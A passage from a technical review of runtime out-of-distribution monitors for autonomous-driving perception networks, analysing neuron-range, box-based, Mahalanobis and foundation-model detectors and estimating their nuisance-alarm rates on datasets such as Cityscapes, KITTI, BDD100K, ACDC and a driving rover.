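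For example, a neuron that computes $2a - 3b$ has the value 1.4 in a training frame where $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.2$. With $\Delta = 0.1$, $a$ may lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, so the neuron's value may lie between 0.9 and 1.9. The monitor adds this whole interval to the neuron's range. Over several layers, the calculation treats values as if they could vary independently even when they can't, so the computed interval may be wider than any real disturbance would produce. In the on-off version, a neuron whose interval straddles the threshold counts as both on and off.

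By construction, the monitor cannot raise an alarm on a new frame that differs from some training frame by no more than $\Delta$ in every value at the chosen layer. This guarantee covers sensor noise and slight dimming if $\Delta$ is large enough. It probably doesn't cover a low sun, which can change large parts of the image by far more than a small $\Delta$. A $\Delta$ large enough to cover it would make the ranges so wide that the monitor might accept almost anything.

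The guarantee also has a drawback, because it depends on closeness to the training data and not on correct perception. If a tiny disturbance within $\Delta$ causes the network to make a serious mistake, as deliberate attacks can, the monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm.

Ordinary ranges gave a frame false-alarm rate of 0.62% at best, and widening them reduced it to 0.125%. At 10 frames a second, flagged frames would drop from about 223 to about 45 an hour. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected the tested departures from the design domain (darkness, a construction site and ice on the track) about as often as before.

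The one-paragraph evaluation omits the number of test frames, the number of drives, the value of $\Delta$ and the detection rates. The two percentages would fit a test of 800 frames with five false alarms before the repair and one after it. At 10 frames a second, that would be 80 seconds of driving. Even if the frames were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the improved rate would run from about 0.003% to 0.7%, or about one to 250 flagged frames an hour. An 80% reduction on such a small sample is encouraging but weak evidence.

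Cheng also found monitors with no false alarms, some of which hardly ever raised a warning. A range monitor can avoid false alarms because its ranges fit normal driving well or because they are too wide to exclude anything, and the false-alarm rate alone doesn't show which.

### Counting stray neurons in a street-scene detector

Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues (2022), a team from Audi and two German research institutions, adapted the idea to a full object detector in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*. They monitored PolyYolo, trained on the Cityscapes street scenes, and replaced each neuron's minimum and maximum with its training mean plus or minus about two standard deviations. If a neuron's values follow a bell curve, roughly 5% of ordinary values fall outside that range. With 100 independent neurons, a monitor that raised an alarm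 whenever any single neuron went out of range would flag more than 99% of normal frames, so they used the share of neurons out of range as the score.

An earlier version for image classifiers kept separate ranges for each class. Hashemi and colleagues dropped the per-class ranges because a street scene may contain a car, a pedestrian and a dozen other objects, and most neurons in the layer don't respond specifically to any one of them. Their monitor checks each image once.

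The monitor compares each new image with a calibration set of 100 Cityscapes images that were not used to compute the neuron ranges. It calculates the share of calibration images that are at least as unusual as the new one, and raises an alarm when this share is about 5% or less. The false-alarm rate on ordinary images should therefore be roughly 5%.

| Test images (100 of each) | Flagged, last activation layer | Flagged, last normalisation layer |
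|---|---|---|
| New Cityscapes images | 3 | 6 |
| Weak random noise (variance 0.02) | 7 | 9 |
| Stronger random noise (variance 0.04) | 91 | 92 |
| Weak adversarial attack | 65 | 61 |
| KITTI | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 | 100 | 100 |

The first row agrees with the design. Three to six flagged images in 100 would mean 1,080 to 2,160 flagged frames an hour. A stricter threshold would reduce this, but with 100 calibration images, the strictest possible rule is to flag a frame only if it is more unusual than all of them. An exchangeable frame has a probability of up to 1 in 101 of meeting that rule, which would still mean up to about 360 flagged frames an hour. Guaranteeing a rate of at most one an hour would take about 36,000 calibration frames, and the earlier objection about frames from the same drive applies to those too.

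The last two rows matter more for nuisance alarms. KITTI was recorded from a car in a German city, much like Cityscapes, and A2D2 is Audi's driving dataset. The monitor flagged every image from both, and Hashemi and colleagues count all 200 alarms as correct because the images came from other datasets. They don't report how well PolyYolo performed on these images. If it still found most of the cars and pedestrians, nearly all of the alarms were false from a driver's point of view. A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped with KITTI, because in an earlier run all 100 randomly chosen images scored as more unusual than every image in the calibration set.

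In the paper's example image, weak noise sharply reduced the number of objects that PolyYolo detected, although the network still found large ones. The monitor flagged only 7 or 9 of the images with weak noise, hardly more than it flagged among clean images, whereas it reacted to a change of dataset every time.

One likely explanation is that many of the monitored neurons correspond to fixed positions in the image. Changing the camera's height or lens shifts the horizon, road and sky in the image, which could push a large share of neurons out of range at once. The experiment doesn't separate this cause from others.

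### Thousands of boxes around individual objects

Setting a range for each neuron defines one big box in the space of activations. If cars seen from behind and cars seen from the side form two separate clusters, a box around both also contains the empty space between them, and the monitor misses unfamiliar objects whose activations fall there. *BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) fits many small boxes instead.

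The monitor works inside Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, and checks each detected object separately. Every object has a vector of 1,024 activations. For each class, such as "car", an algorithm sorts the training vectors into clusters and puts a tight box around each cluster. A single class may have several thousand boxes. When the network reports a car, the monitor accepts the detection if the object's vector lies inside any of the car boxes and otherwise treats the object as unknown.

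Tight boxes would be far too strict. In one set of tests, Wu and colleagues aimed for 100 to 300 vectors per cluster. With 1,024 neurons, the bound $2d/(n+1)$ is well above 1, so it doesn't guarantee that a new car will fit inside the box for its own cluster. They therefore enlarged the boxes until they held 95% of the vectors from known objects. The 5% false-alarm rate is a setting, as it was for Keser and colleagues, and they report no separate measurement of it on driving data from elsewhere.

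The unknown objects came from COCO, Open Images and PASCAL VOC, three collections of everyday photographs. Wu and colleagues compared their monitor with VOS, a method that trains the detector on artificial outliers. They measured FPR95, the share of detections on these photographs that each method wrongly accepted as known objects. With networks trained on KITTI, FPR95 ranged from 1.6% to 9.9% for the monitor and from 2.4% to 19.0% for VOS. With networks trained on BDD100K, a larger and more varied driving collection, it ranged from 8.5% to 47.7% for the monitor and from 21.3% to 53.6% for VOS.

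The poorer results on BDD100K may be due to its variety. When boxes cover many kinds of street and weather, fewer inputs fall outside them and count as unknown. But the two sets of networks also differed greatly in how well they detected objects, so variety may not be the only reason.

A 5% rejection rate per object is very high in traffic. A pretrained model counted about 186,000 objects of known classes in the 10,000 BDD100K test images, or nearly 19 per image. If the monitored detector found all of them, the monitor would wrongly reject almost one object per frame, or about 33,000 an hour at 10 frames a second.

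The effect of a false rejection depends on how the vehicle handles rejected objects. If the planning software still treats them as obstacles, a false rejection does little harm. If the software discards them, the car ignores one in twenty correctly detected road users. If each rejection triggers a handover, handovers would be too frequent for the system to be usable.

### Known objects in the "unknown" test sets

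All of these object-level scores depend on the photographs in the OOD sets containing no objects from the classes that the detector knows, so that every detection in them is a mistake. The same team later found that some photographs did contain such objects. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) ran a detector for more than 500 classes over the Open Images test set that VOS had introduced and later papers had reused. Of its 1,852 images, 104 contained known objects. There were 220 of these objects in all, equal to 13.8% of the detections by the BDD100K network and 12.8% of those by a network trained on PASCAL VOC.

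Known objects in the "unknown" set inflate the measured miss rate, because correctly accepted cars and pedestrians count as misses. Suppose a monitor accepts 95% of known objects and 40% of unknown ones. If 13.8% of the detections in the "unknown" set are really cars and pedestrians, its measured FPR95 will be about 48% instead of 40%. Wu and colleagues found that removing the contaminated images lowered FPR95 by 5.6 percentage points for BDD100K and 9.9 for PASCAL VOC.

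So earlier monitors were somewhat better at catching unknown objects than their published scores indicate. The contamination also hides some false alarms, because when a monitor rejects a real car in one of these photographs, the rejection is counted as detecting an unknown object. The 5% false-alarm setting is unaffected because it comes from other images.

*FindMeIfYouCan* confirmed the problem in an independent check by hand, which found people or parts of people in 106 of the OOD images and dining tables, a known class for PASCAL VOC networks, in 142. Even after cleaning, the evaluation leaves out unknown objects that get no box, and there are many of them. A standard Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K detected nothing in 59% of the Open Images test photographs. On the cleaned sets for BDD100K networks, activation-based detectors identified only about 9% of the labelled unknown objects at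 thresholds that rejected 5% of known ones. The comparison covered distance and density scores but no range monitors.

In their 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues also tested BAM on new, filtered test sets. On a YOLO detector trained on BDD100K, BAM accepted 75% to 78% of the detections on unknown objects, far more than in 2024. Removing contamination should lower this figure, so the increase more likely arose because the researchers had first fine-tuned the detector to ignore unfamiliar objects. Only 218 false detections remained in the two test sets, presumably the hardest ones. The paper also gives results for two other detectors, but their BDD100K figures match each other to four decimal places for all seven monitors, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

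The fine-tuning may be more useful than the monitor. Wu and colleagues trained the detector to treat about 2,000 images of similar-looking but unknown objects as background. This cut false detections on the two test sets from 1,367 to 218, whereas adding a nearest-neighbour monitor to the original detector cut them only to 734. Fine-tuning lowered detection accuracy on known objects by about one percentage point and added no alarms. But it only stops the detector from mistaking an unfamiliar object for a known one, and doesn't alert the car to the object's presence.

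Errors in the opposite direction affect the false-alarm rate itself. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K test images contain at least one object of an unknown class, with 8,129 such objects in total. If the network mistakes one of them for a car and the monitor rejects it, the rejection is correct, but the benchmark records a false alarm. The effect could be large. The unknown objects make up 4.2% of all objects counted, so if the network drew a box around every one and the monitor rejected them all, the true false-alarm rate would be about 0.8% instead of 5%. In practice, the network will ignore many of them, so the true rate will lie between these two figures.

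Wu and colleagues also blame known objects that look odd, such as birds of unusual shape or colour. These often score as more unusual than real unknown objects, so the developer has to loosen the threshold to accept 95% of known objects. Without them, BAM's FPR95 on one PASCAL VOC test fell from 53% to 45%. They recommend reporting results both with and without such outliers. Only the results that include them are relevant to an alarm rate on the road, because a car with an unfamiliar body shape is this kind of outlier, and a test that excludes it would miss the nuisance alarms it would cause.

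## Cityscapes-trained detectors on other cities, cameras and weather

Cityscapes shows daytime streets in mostly good weather. Two research groups started with Cityscapes, then ran detectors on images from other places, cameras and seasons. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) also measured how well perception worked on the new images, which Hashemi and colleagues didn't do for KITTI and A2D2. Keser and colleagues tested many more detectors, on images with artificial and real weather, but measured perception only on Indian roads.

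### Giving up pixels to reduce errors

Henriksson and colleagues used three published networks for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The networks were PSPNet and a larger and a smaller version of DeepLabv3+, all trained on Cityscapes. The usual measure of accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), which for each class divides the number of pixels that have the class in both the prediction and the label by the number that have it in either. On new Cityscapes images, each network's IoU, averaged over 19 classes, was between 80% and 82%.

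A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes outputs 19 numbers for each pixel, one per class. Henriksson and colleagues collected these outputs for up to a million correctly labelled training pixels per class and computed each class's mean and covariance. On a new image, their detector computes the Mahalanobis distance from each pixel's outputs to the mean of its predicted class, and discards the prediction if the distance exceeds a threshold. The detector therefore uses the activations of the network's last layer rather than its hidden features.

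Risk is one minus the IoU of the pixels that remain, and coverage is the share of labelled pixels that still have a prediction. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk. Henriksson and colleagues set hypothetical safety requirements of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage.

| Test images | PSPNet: IoU | PSPNet: pixels kept at 15% risk | Larger DeepLabv3+: IoU | Larger DeepLabv3+: pixels kept at 15% risk |
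|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 82.5% | 99.2% | 81.0% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, training split | 74.4% | 94.6% | 76.1% | 98.3% |
| KITTI-360, validation split | 72.8% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 59.4% | 0.3% | 68.8% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 46.9% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.1% | 0.2% | 57.3% | 0.1% |

KITTI-360 comes from Karlsruhe, Germany, and none of the three networks had trained on it, despite the name "training split". Both networks in the table met the requirements on KITTI-360, but neither met them on A2D2 or BDD100K.

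A car shouldn't rely on a network whose IoU has fallen to 47%, so an alarm on most of the American frames in BDD100K would be justified. Counting alarms on this dataset therefore can't give a false-alarm rate. That would require knowing on which frames the network was still good enough, which the average IoU over the whole dataset doesn't show.

But rejecting 99.9% of the pixels doesn't mean that 99.9% of them were wrong. Suppose the network labels a share $a$ of all pixels correctly. Each wrong pixel counts against two classes, the one the network chose and the true one. If one pools all the classes, then

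$$\text{IoU} = \frac{a}{a + 2(1-a)} = \frac{a}{2-a}$$

An IoU of 47% corresponds to about 64% correct pixels. The true share of correct pixels is probably higher, because the published figures are averages over classes, with traffic signs given as much weight as the road. IoU can vary widely between classes. In *FisherTune* (2025), a newer network trained on Cityscapes reached 88% for road and 89% for cars on BDD100K, but only 39% for traffic signs and 44% for poles, with a class average of 63%.

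So on the American images, PSPNet had probably classified well over half of the rejected pixels correctly. Its detector rejected them because it was worse at separating correct pixels from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 on American images compared with 0.89 on new Cityscapes images. On several datasets, stricter thresholds raised PSPNet's risk, which means the detector was removing too many correct pixels along with the incorrect ones.

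The 15% risk limit also exaggerates the contrast between datasets. On A2D2, the larger DeepLabv3+ kept 43% of pixels at that limit, and keeping 50% would have raised the risk to only 15.24%. On BDD100K, keeping 50% required a risk of 28.6%.

None of these percentages is a frame false-alarm rate. On new Cityscapes images, PSPNet had no prediction for 0.8% of pixels at the 15% limit, or about 17,000 pixels in an image of two million. If a single such pixel were enough to raise an alarm, practically every frame would raise one. One reason Keser and colleagues give for judging whole images is that avoiding even one false positive among so many pixels requires far more accurate predictions. A developer could instead raise an alarm when coverage falls below a threshold, for example 50%, but Henriksson and colleagues don't report how many frames would trigger it.

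### What changed besides the city

PSPNet kept 95% of pixels on KITTI-360 and 0.3% on A2D2. Both datasets come from Germany, so the country can't be the reason. One difference is that the KITTI-360 annotators built on the Cityscapes labelling rules, whereas A2D2 divides some classes more finely, such as by separating drivable cobblestones from normal street. Henriksson and colleagues matched class names but didn't merge the finer classes. A network that labels cobblestones "road" may therefore be marked wrong for a sensible answer, and rejecting that answer then looks like a success.

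BDD100K uses the same classes as the Cityscapes benchmark, so different class definitions can't explain the collapse there. The camera is a better candidate, since some BDD100K images don't even look straight ahead. Weather probably explains little. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, went through the 10,000 BDD100K images with pixel labels by hand and found only 1,346 with fog, darkness, rain or snow. (Henriksson and colleagues used the 3,643 images whose location they could recover, so the share in their sample may differ.)

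Dataset swaps can overstate the nuisance-alarm rate when an unfamiliar camera angle triggers alarms. A carmaker normally fits a known camera at a known height and can collect training data with it, so those alarms would never occur on the road. Alarms triggered by a low sun would still occur on every clear evening. Dataset swaps can also hide nuisance alarms by counting them as correct.

Road Anomaly, a common test set for detectors of unusual objects, has the same problem. According to *ATTA*, some of its pictures were taken from beside the road and some have deliberately blurred backgrounds, in addition to the differences in weather and road surface. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* concludes that designers of such detectors shouldn't assume the rest of the scene stays the same, and suggests combining the detectors with methods that help a network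 generalise to new places.

Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds on each image, spaced between the smallest and largest distance in that image, and averaged the results at each step. The thirtieth threshold can therefore be a short distance in one image and a long one in another. They describe this procedure as infeasible in a moving vehicle and as showing the best the method could do. A vehicle needs one fixed threshold, chosen in advance. To estimate false alarms, one would choose it on Cityscapes and count what it rejects in Karlsruhe without changing it. The published coverage figures instead depend on labels from the test set, because finding the coverage at 15% risk requires measuring the risk.

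The 100 KITTI images that Hashemi and colleagues' range monitor flagged also come from Karlsruhe, where all three segmentation networks still reached an IoU of 71% to 76%. If the monitored object detector performed similarly well there, many of those 100 alarms were false. It is much harder to say whether many alarms on A2D2 were false, because the networks' IoU there ranged from 53% to 69%.

### Scoring whole frames with general-purpose networks

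The benchmark by Keser and colleagues covers 19 general-purpose image networks from four families. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, DINO and DINOv2 were trained on unlabeled images, and Grounding DINO finds objects that match a written description.

To score the feature vectors, Keser and colleagues tried five statistical models of the training data. The simplest compares the new vector with the training mean, and the most successful one overall was a normalizing flow. This is a network $g$ that learns to transform the training vectors until they follow a standard bell curve in every direction. Because the transformation is reversible, it gives a probability density for any new vector $f$:

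$$p(f) = \mathcal{N}\big(g(f);\,0, I\big)\,\left|\det J_g(f)\right|$$

The first factor is the height of the bell curve at the transformed point. The second, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives, corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space there. With one feature and $g(f) = (f-3)/2$, a frame with $f=3$ maps to the centre of the bell curve and gets a density of about 0.2, while a frame with $f=9$ maps to a point three units from the centre and gets about 0.002. A real flow can bend the space as well as shift and scale it, so it can fit a training set of almost any shape.

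The best combination used Grounding DINO's larger image network, SwinB, with a flow. Its AUROC was 0.95 on real obstacles in the road, 0.99 on painted-in objects and 1.00 on heavy artificial fog and artificial rain. The seven older scores, all computed on a DeepLabv3+ network, did much worse on obstacles. The energy score's AUROC was about 0.50 on all four tests. At the usual threshold, which flags 5% of normal frames by design, it flagged only 1% of rainy frames, but it also flagged only 3% of frames with obstacles.

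The comparison isn't quite fair to the older scores, because SwinB is a more powerful network. A comparison between two ResNet50 networks is more useful for nuisance alarms. One was trained on ImageNet labels and the other, from CLIP, was trained on captions. Both used a Gaussian mixture, a density model that adds up several bell curves.

| ResNet50 trained on | Real obstacles flagged | Heavy artificial fog flagged | Artificial rain flagged |
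|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 38% | 72% | 77% |
| Captions (CLIP) | 64% | 53% | 57% |

The ImageNet version scores higher in fog and rain under Keser and colleagues' scoring. The CLIP version looks more suitable for a car that has to drive in both, because it flagged more of the obstacles and fewer of the frames in which only the weather had changed. This agrees with the *ClusterMine* result that detectors built on captioned images tolerate sketches and renditions comparatively well. Whether the CLIP version would be the better choice in a vehicle depends on how much fog the perception network can handle.

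### Artificial weather and real weather

Most of the artificial conditions are edits of Cityscapes images, so the streets and the camera stay the same. For real conditions, Keser and colleagues used ACDC, a Swiss dataset of fog, night, rain and snow. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded each ACDC route in bad conditions, then again on a clear day, and matched the frames by GPS.

For this test, Keser and colleagues fitted new monitors to ACDC's own clear-weather images instead of Cityscapes. This design is much cleaner than a dataset swap because it removes the change of country and most of the change of camera. The artificial and real results below therefore come from separately fitted monitors, each set to flag 5% of clear frames.

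| Image network, with a flow | Artificial: light fog | Heavy fog | Lens flare | Rain | Real: fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, SwinB | 64% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 98% | 65% | 96% |
| CLIP, RN50x64 | 33% | 79% | 53% | 96% | 96% | 77% | 78% | 97% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 26% | 66% | 43% | 97% | 50% | 77% | 32% | 52% |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | 12% | 30% | 20% | 63% | 41% | 61% | 33% | 62% |

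Alarm rates on artificial rain or fog can be a poor guide to alarm rates in real weather. The DINO monitor flagged 97% of frames with artificial rain, which puts drops on the lens, but 32% of real rainy frames. Keser and colleagues describe the real images as mainly showing wet roads after the rain, although Sakaridis and colleagues write that they kept only stretches where each condition was intense. By either account, a developer who used artificial rain to check for nuisance alarms would greatly overestimate the alarms from wet roads. With light artificial fog, the developer could instead underestimate alarms, since the CLIP monitor flagged 33% of those frames but 96% of the real foggy ones.

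For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera in front of the windshield for clear and night recordings but behind it for fog, rain and snow. A monitor could therefore react partly to the glass in those three conditions, though not at night. The glass alone can't explain the SwinB monitor's results in those conditions, because it accepted 35% of the rain frames, all taken through the windshield.

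DINOv2 raised the fewest alarms in most columns, but its training data included both Cityscapes and ACDC. Keser and colleagues note this overlap and argue that leaked test data doesn't explain their best results, because other networks did better by their scoring. The overlap could still have reduced DINOv2's nuisance alarms, since a network already trained on images of Swiss snow may represent it as ordinary. A carmaker might therefore see more alarms from DINOv2 on its own recordings than this test suggests.

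ACDC's validation set is small, with 106 night images and 100 images for each other condition. If the monitor missed two of the 106 night images, the 95% confidence interval for the share flagged runs from about 93% to nearly 100%. For rain, it runs from 55% to 74%. These intervals treat the images as independent, which is more reasonable here than for video because Sakaridis and colleagues selected images at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.

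### An hour of night driving

At 10 frames a second, the SwinB monitor would flag about 35,000 of the 36,000 frames in an hour of such night driving. That frame rate is realistic, since Keser and colleagues measured 16 frames a second for SwinB's feature extraction on a data-centre graphics card. A driver would see a single warning that came on at dusk and mostly stayed on.

How often the alarm would switch off and on again depends on how the missed frames cluster, which still images can't show. As a rough estimate, suppose each 20-second stretch of road is either flagged throughout or not at all, independently of the previous one. If a share $p$ of stretches is flagged, a new alarm starts about $180 \, p\,(1-p)$ times an hour.

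| Conditions | Stretches flagged | Time under alarm per hour | New alarms per hour | Average length of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 5% | 3 minutes | 9 | 21 seconds |
| Rain | 65% | 39 minutes | 41 | 57 seconds |
| Night | 98% | 59 minutes | 4 | 17 minutes |

At night the monitor is in alarm almost all the time, even though night has the fewest alarms per hour of the three conditions. The hourly rate is therefore informative only together with the time spent in alarm. The clear-day rate is also poor, since the monitor would raise nine alarms an hour with no change in the weather.

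The SwinB monitor flags 84% of daytime frames with a real obstacle in the road. At night its alarm is always on, so it also can't alert the driver when an obstacle appears.

Raising the threshold would reduce alarms more in rain than at night. The monitor's AUROC was 0.99 for night and 0.89 for rain. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 0.2% of clear frames would still flag roughly two thirds of night frames but only about 13% of rain frames. These are rough estimates because the real scores don't fit this assumption exactly. At the 5% threshold, it predicts that 54% of rain frames would be flagged, but the measured figure is 65%.

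These datasets are also too small to confirm a much lower clear-weather false-alarm rate. The 500 Cityscapes validation images can't resolve rates below 0.2%. Even a monitor that flagged none of them could have a true rate of up to 0.6% at 95% confidence, or about 215 false alarms an hour. ACDC has only 406 clear validation images, so its upper bound is slightly higher.

An ordinary night drive may also produce fewer alarms than this calculation suggests, because Sakaridis and colleagues picked complex, varied scenes for ACDC and wanted the conditions to be clearly present. A well-lit main road at night is probably closer to the daytime images than much of ACDC is. But a monitor that flags 98% of the difficult night frames would have to flag far fewer of the easy ones for a driver to tolerate it.

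### How closely the alarms follow perception errors

Whether the night alarms are false depends on how well the monitored perception network works at night. Sakaridis and colleagues tested a DeepLabv3+ network trained only on Cityscapes and measured an IoU of 25% at night, against roughly 80% on Cityscapes itself. A monitor on that network should raise an alarm in the dark. Newer networks do much better, as *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025) shows for one that combines two large pretrained models and was also trained on Cityscapes.

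| Condition in ACDC | Flagged by SwinB monitor | Flagged by CLIP RN50x64 monitor | IoU of DeepLabv3+ | IoU of the network in *Mamba as a Bridge* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 98% | 77% | 25.0% | 57.9% |
| Snow | 96% | 97% | 42.0% | 74.9% |
| Fog | 92% | 96% | 45.7% | 82.3% |
| Rain | 65% | 78% | 50.0% | 78.6% |

The lower the older network's IoU in a condition, the more alarms the SwinB monitor raised. With only four conditions, this could easily be luck. The CLIP monitor showed no such pattern, and it flagged night least often even though night was the hardest condition for both perception networks.

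The match also doesn't hold for the newer network. That network performs best in fog, with an IoU of 82%, yet the SwinB monitor flags 92% of foggy frames. Many of those alarms would be false. The monitor doesn't use the perception network, so if a carmaker improves perception and leaves the monitor unchanged, the share of false alarms goes up. The remedy would be to refit the monitor whenever perception improves, on data from the conditions that perception can now handle.

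Keser and colleagues tested the link between alarms and errors directly on the Indian Driving Dataset. Its images come from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, according to *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023). *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation* (2022) reports that they contain animals and auto rickshaws, which Cityscapes has no labels for. Switching from Cityscapes to this dataset changes the objects, streets and camera at the same time.

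Three DeepLabv3+ networks of different sizes, all trained on Cityscapes, labelled the Indian images. The SwinB monitor, this time fitted to Cityscapes, ranked the images by how unusual they were, and Keser and colleagues discarded the most unusual in three steps.

| Images kept | IoU, ResNet50 | IoU, ResNet101 | IoU, MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
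| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

IoU rises at every step for all three networks, so the ranking contains some information about errors, even though the monitor has no access to the networks. Keser and colleagues present this as evidence that the monitor can identify risky inputs.

Discarding three quarters of the images improved the results only slightly, because most of those images were segmented almost as well as the ones the monitor kept. If IoU averaged evenly over images, which is only approximately true, the discarded images would have an IoU of about 41.6% for ResNet50, less than eight points below the images kept. Mean accuracy per class, the average share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, rose even less, from 62.8% on all images to 65.2% on those kept. The same calculation gives about 62.1% for the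 discarded images.

These figures may understate the benefit. A network that has never learned the class "auto rickshaw" can't label one correctly, and an evaluation limited to the 19 Cityscapes classes, like the one in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, ignores those pixels. An alarm on a street full of rickshaws could therefore be useful without improving the IoU. Keser and colleagues also expect a larger gain on a mixture of Indian and German scenes, where the monitor's choice would be easier.

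The experiment ranked Indian images against one another instead of applying the threshold used in the rest of the benchmark, which accepts 95% of German frames. At that threshold, the SwinB monitor flags practically every Indian image, including those in the most familiar quarter. A car with this monitor would be under alarm for the whole drive, so the monitor's modest ability to rank frames would make no difference to the driver. Keser and colleagues note that discarding images assumes a perfectly reliable handover to a perfectly reliable backup driver, and with this monitor the backup driver would have to drive the whole way.

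## Harmless disturbances in front of a small driving robot

Still images can't show whether a vehicle would have coped with the scene. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) therefore ran the tests in *MARMOT* on a small rover that drove itself along taped lanes. They disturbed the rover as it drove and counted alarms separately for recordings in which it still completed its lap. They defined an alarm on one of those laps as false because the rover stayed on the track.

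### The rover and its disturbances

The rover's camera records about 10 frames a second, and a neural network turns each image into a steering command. Ayerdi and colleagues trained this network on 13,325 images from other indoor tracks, then ran it on two new circuits in one room. Circuit 1 has more curves and sharper turns. Circuit 2 is simpler but has broken boundary lines and an extra line inside the track. Without disturbances, the network could drive 30 laps of either circuit without leaving the track.

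Three groups of recordings contain disturbances that the rover survived:

- **Physical disturbances** (9 recordings per circuit). The researchers covered one or both lines, shone a flashlight, darkened the scene, added a fork or an intersection, or placed an obstacle.
- **Mild image filters** (26 per circuit). Software added one of 13 effects, such as fog, blur or noise, to the camera images.
- **Faulty driving networks** (30 per circuit). The researchers replaced the network with one that had learned from noisy images or wrong steering labels, or at an unsuitable learning rate.

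Stronger versions of the same disturbances drove the rover off the track. Those recordings show whether a monitor can predict a failure.

### Monitors that read pixels and steering commands

MarMot, the monitor that Ayerdi and colleagues propose, alters each camera image and passes both versions through the driving network. Four of its checks darken the image, change its contrast, add noise or blur it, all of which should leave the steering command almost unchanged. The fifth mirrors the image, which should reverse the command. If $s$ is the command for the original image and $s_m$ the command for the mirrored one, the score is

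$$u = |-s - s_m|$$

For example, if the network outputs a steering command of 0.30 for the original image and −0.22 for the mirrored one, the expected command for the mirrored image is −0.30 and the score is 0.08.

Ayerdi and colleagues compared MarMot with three other monitors. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first, SelfOracle. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it approximately. Its score is the mean squared pixel difference between the original and reconstructed images, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar scenes. The second monitor is an ensemble of ten separately trained driving networks, scored by the standard deviation of their steering commands. The third, MC Dropout, uses the standard deviation across 16 runs of one network with random neurons switched off.

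None of these scores is computed from the driving network's hidden activations, although Ayerdi and colleagues call the ensemble and MC Dropout "white-box". The false-alarm rates therefore don't apply to activation-based detectors. The same test design can still be used for them, because whether the rover stayed on the track doesn't depend on how a monitor computes its score. The images are public, so a researcher could fit a Mahalanobis or neuron-range detector to a driving network and run it on the same laps.

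*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to monitoring the network's internals by scoring its attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output. The monitor predicted 98% of failures in a simulator. Ayerdi and colleagues left it out of their comparison and consider it too slow for small on-board computers.

### Alarms on laps that the rover completed

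Ayerdi and colleagues set each monitor's threshold 10% above its highest score over seven normal laps of Circuit 1. Without this margin, another lap under the same conditions would have up to a 1 in 8 chance of exceeding the threshold. The margin lowers that chance by an unknown amount.

The table gives the share of recordings with at least one alarm, first for Circuit 1 and then for Circuit 2.

| Monitor | Normal laps (30 / 35) | Mild filters (26 / 26) | Physical disturbances (9 / 9) | Faulty networks (30 / 30) |
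|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror | 0% / 9% | 50% / 8% | 22% / 44% | 53% / 23% |
| MarMot, darken | 0% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 22% / 33% | 23% / 23% |
| MarMot, blur | 0% / 0% | 8% / 0% | 11% / 11% | 20% / 3% |
| MarMot, contrast | 0% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 0% / 11% | 3% / 0% |
| MarMot, noise | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% | 7% / 0% |
| SelfOracle, convolutional autoencoder | 0% / 0% | 8% / 6% | 16% / 20% | 1% / 16% |
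| SelfOracle, three other autoencoders | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Ensemble | 7% / 3% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 43% / 13% |
| MC Dropout | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

(Ayerdi and colleagues give 10% for the mirror check on normal laps of Circuit 2, but three alarms in 35 laps is 9%.)

The darkening check went off in 5 of the 18 laps with harmless physical disturbances, though a developer who tested only normal laps would have expected no false alarms.

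The contrast is larger per hour of driving because the recordings with filters or physical disturbances are shorter than the normal laps. The mirror check raised three alarms in about 32 minutes of normal driving, or roughly 6 an hour. It raised at least 15 in 15 minutes of mild filters, or 60 an hour, and at least 6 in 5 minutes of physical disturbances, or 72 an hour. These last two rates are minimums because Ayerdi and colleagues counted each recording at most once, however many alarms it contained. They apply only during a disturbance, so the rate over a whole drive depends on how often disturbances happen.

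It is debatable whether the alarms on faulty networks are false. A network trained on wrong steering labels may finish one lap and fail on the next, and an engineer would want to know about the fault.

Some monitors avoided false alarms by rarely raising any alarm. The next table combines the results from both circuits and compares alarm rates for disturbances where the rover stayed on the track with those for disturbances that drove it off.

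| Monitor | Filters, stayed on track | Filters, left track | Physical, stayed on track | Physical, left track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror | 29% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
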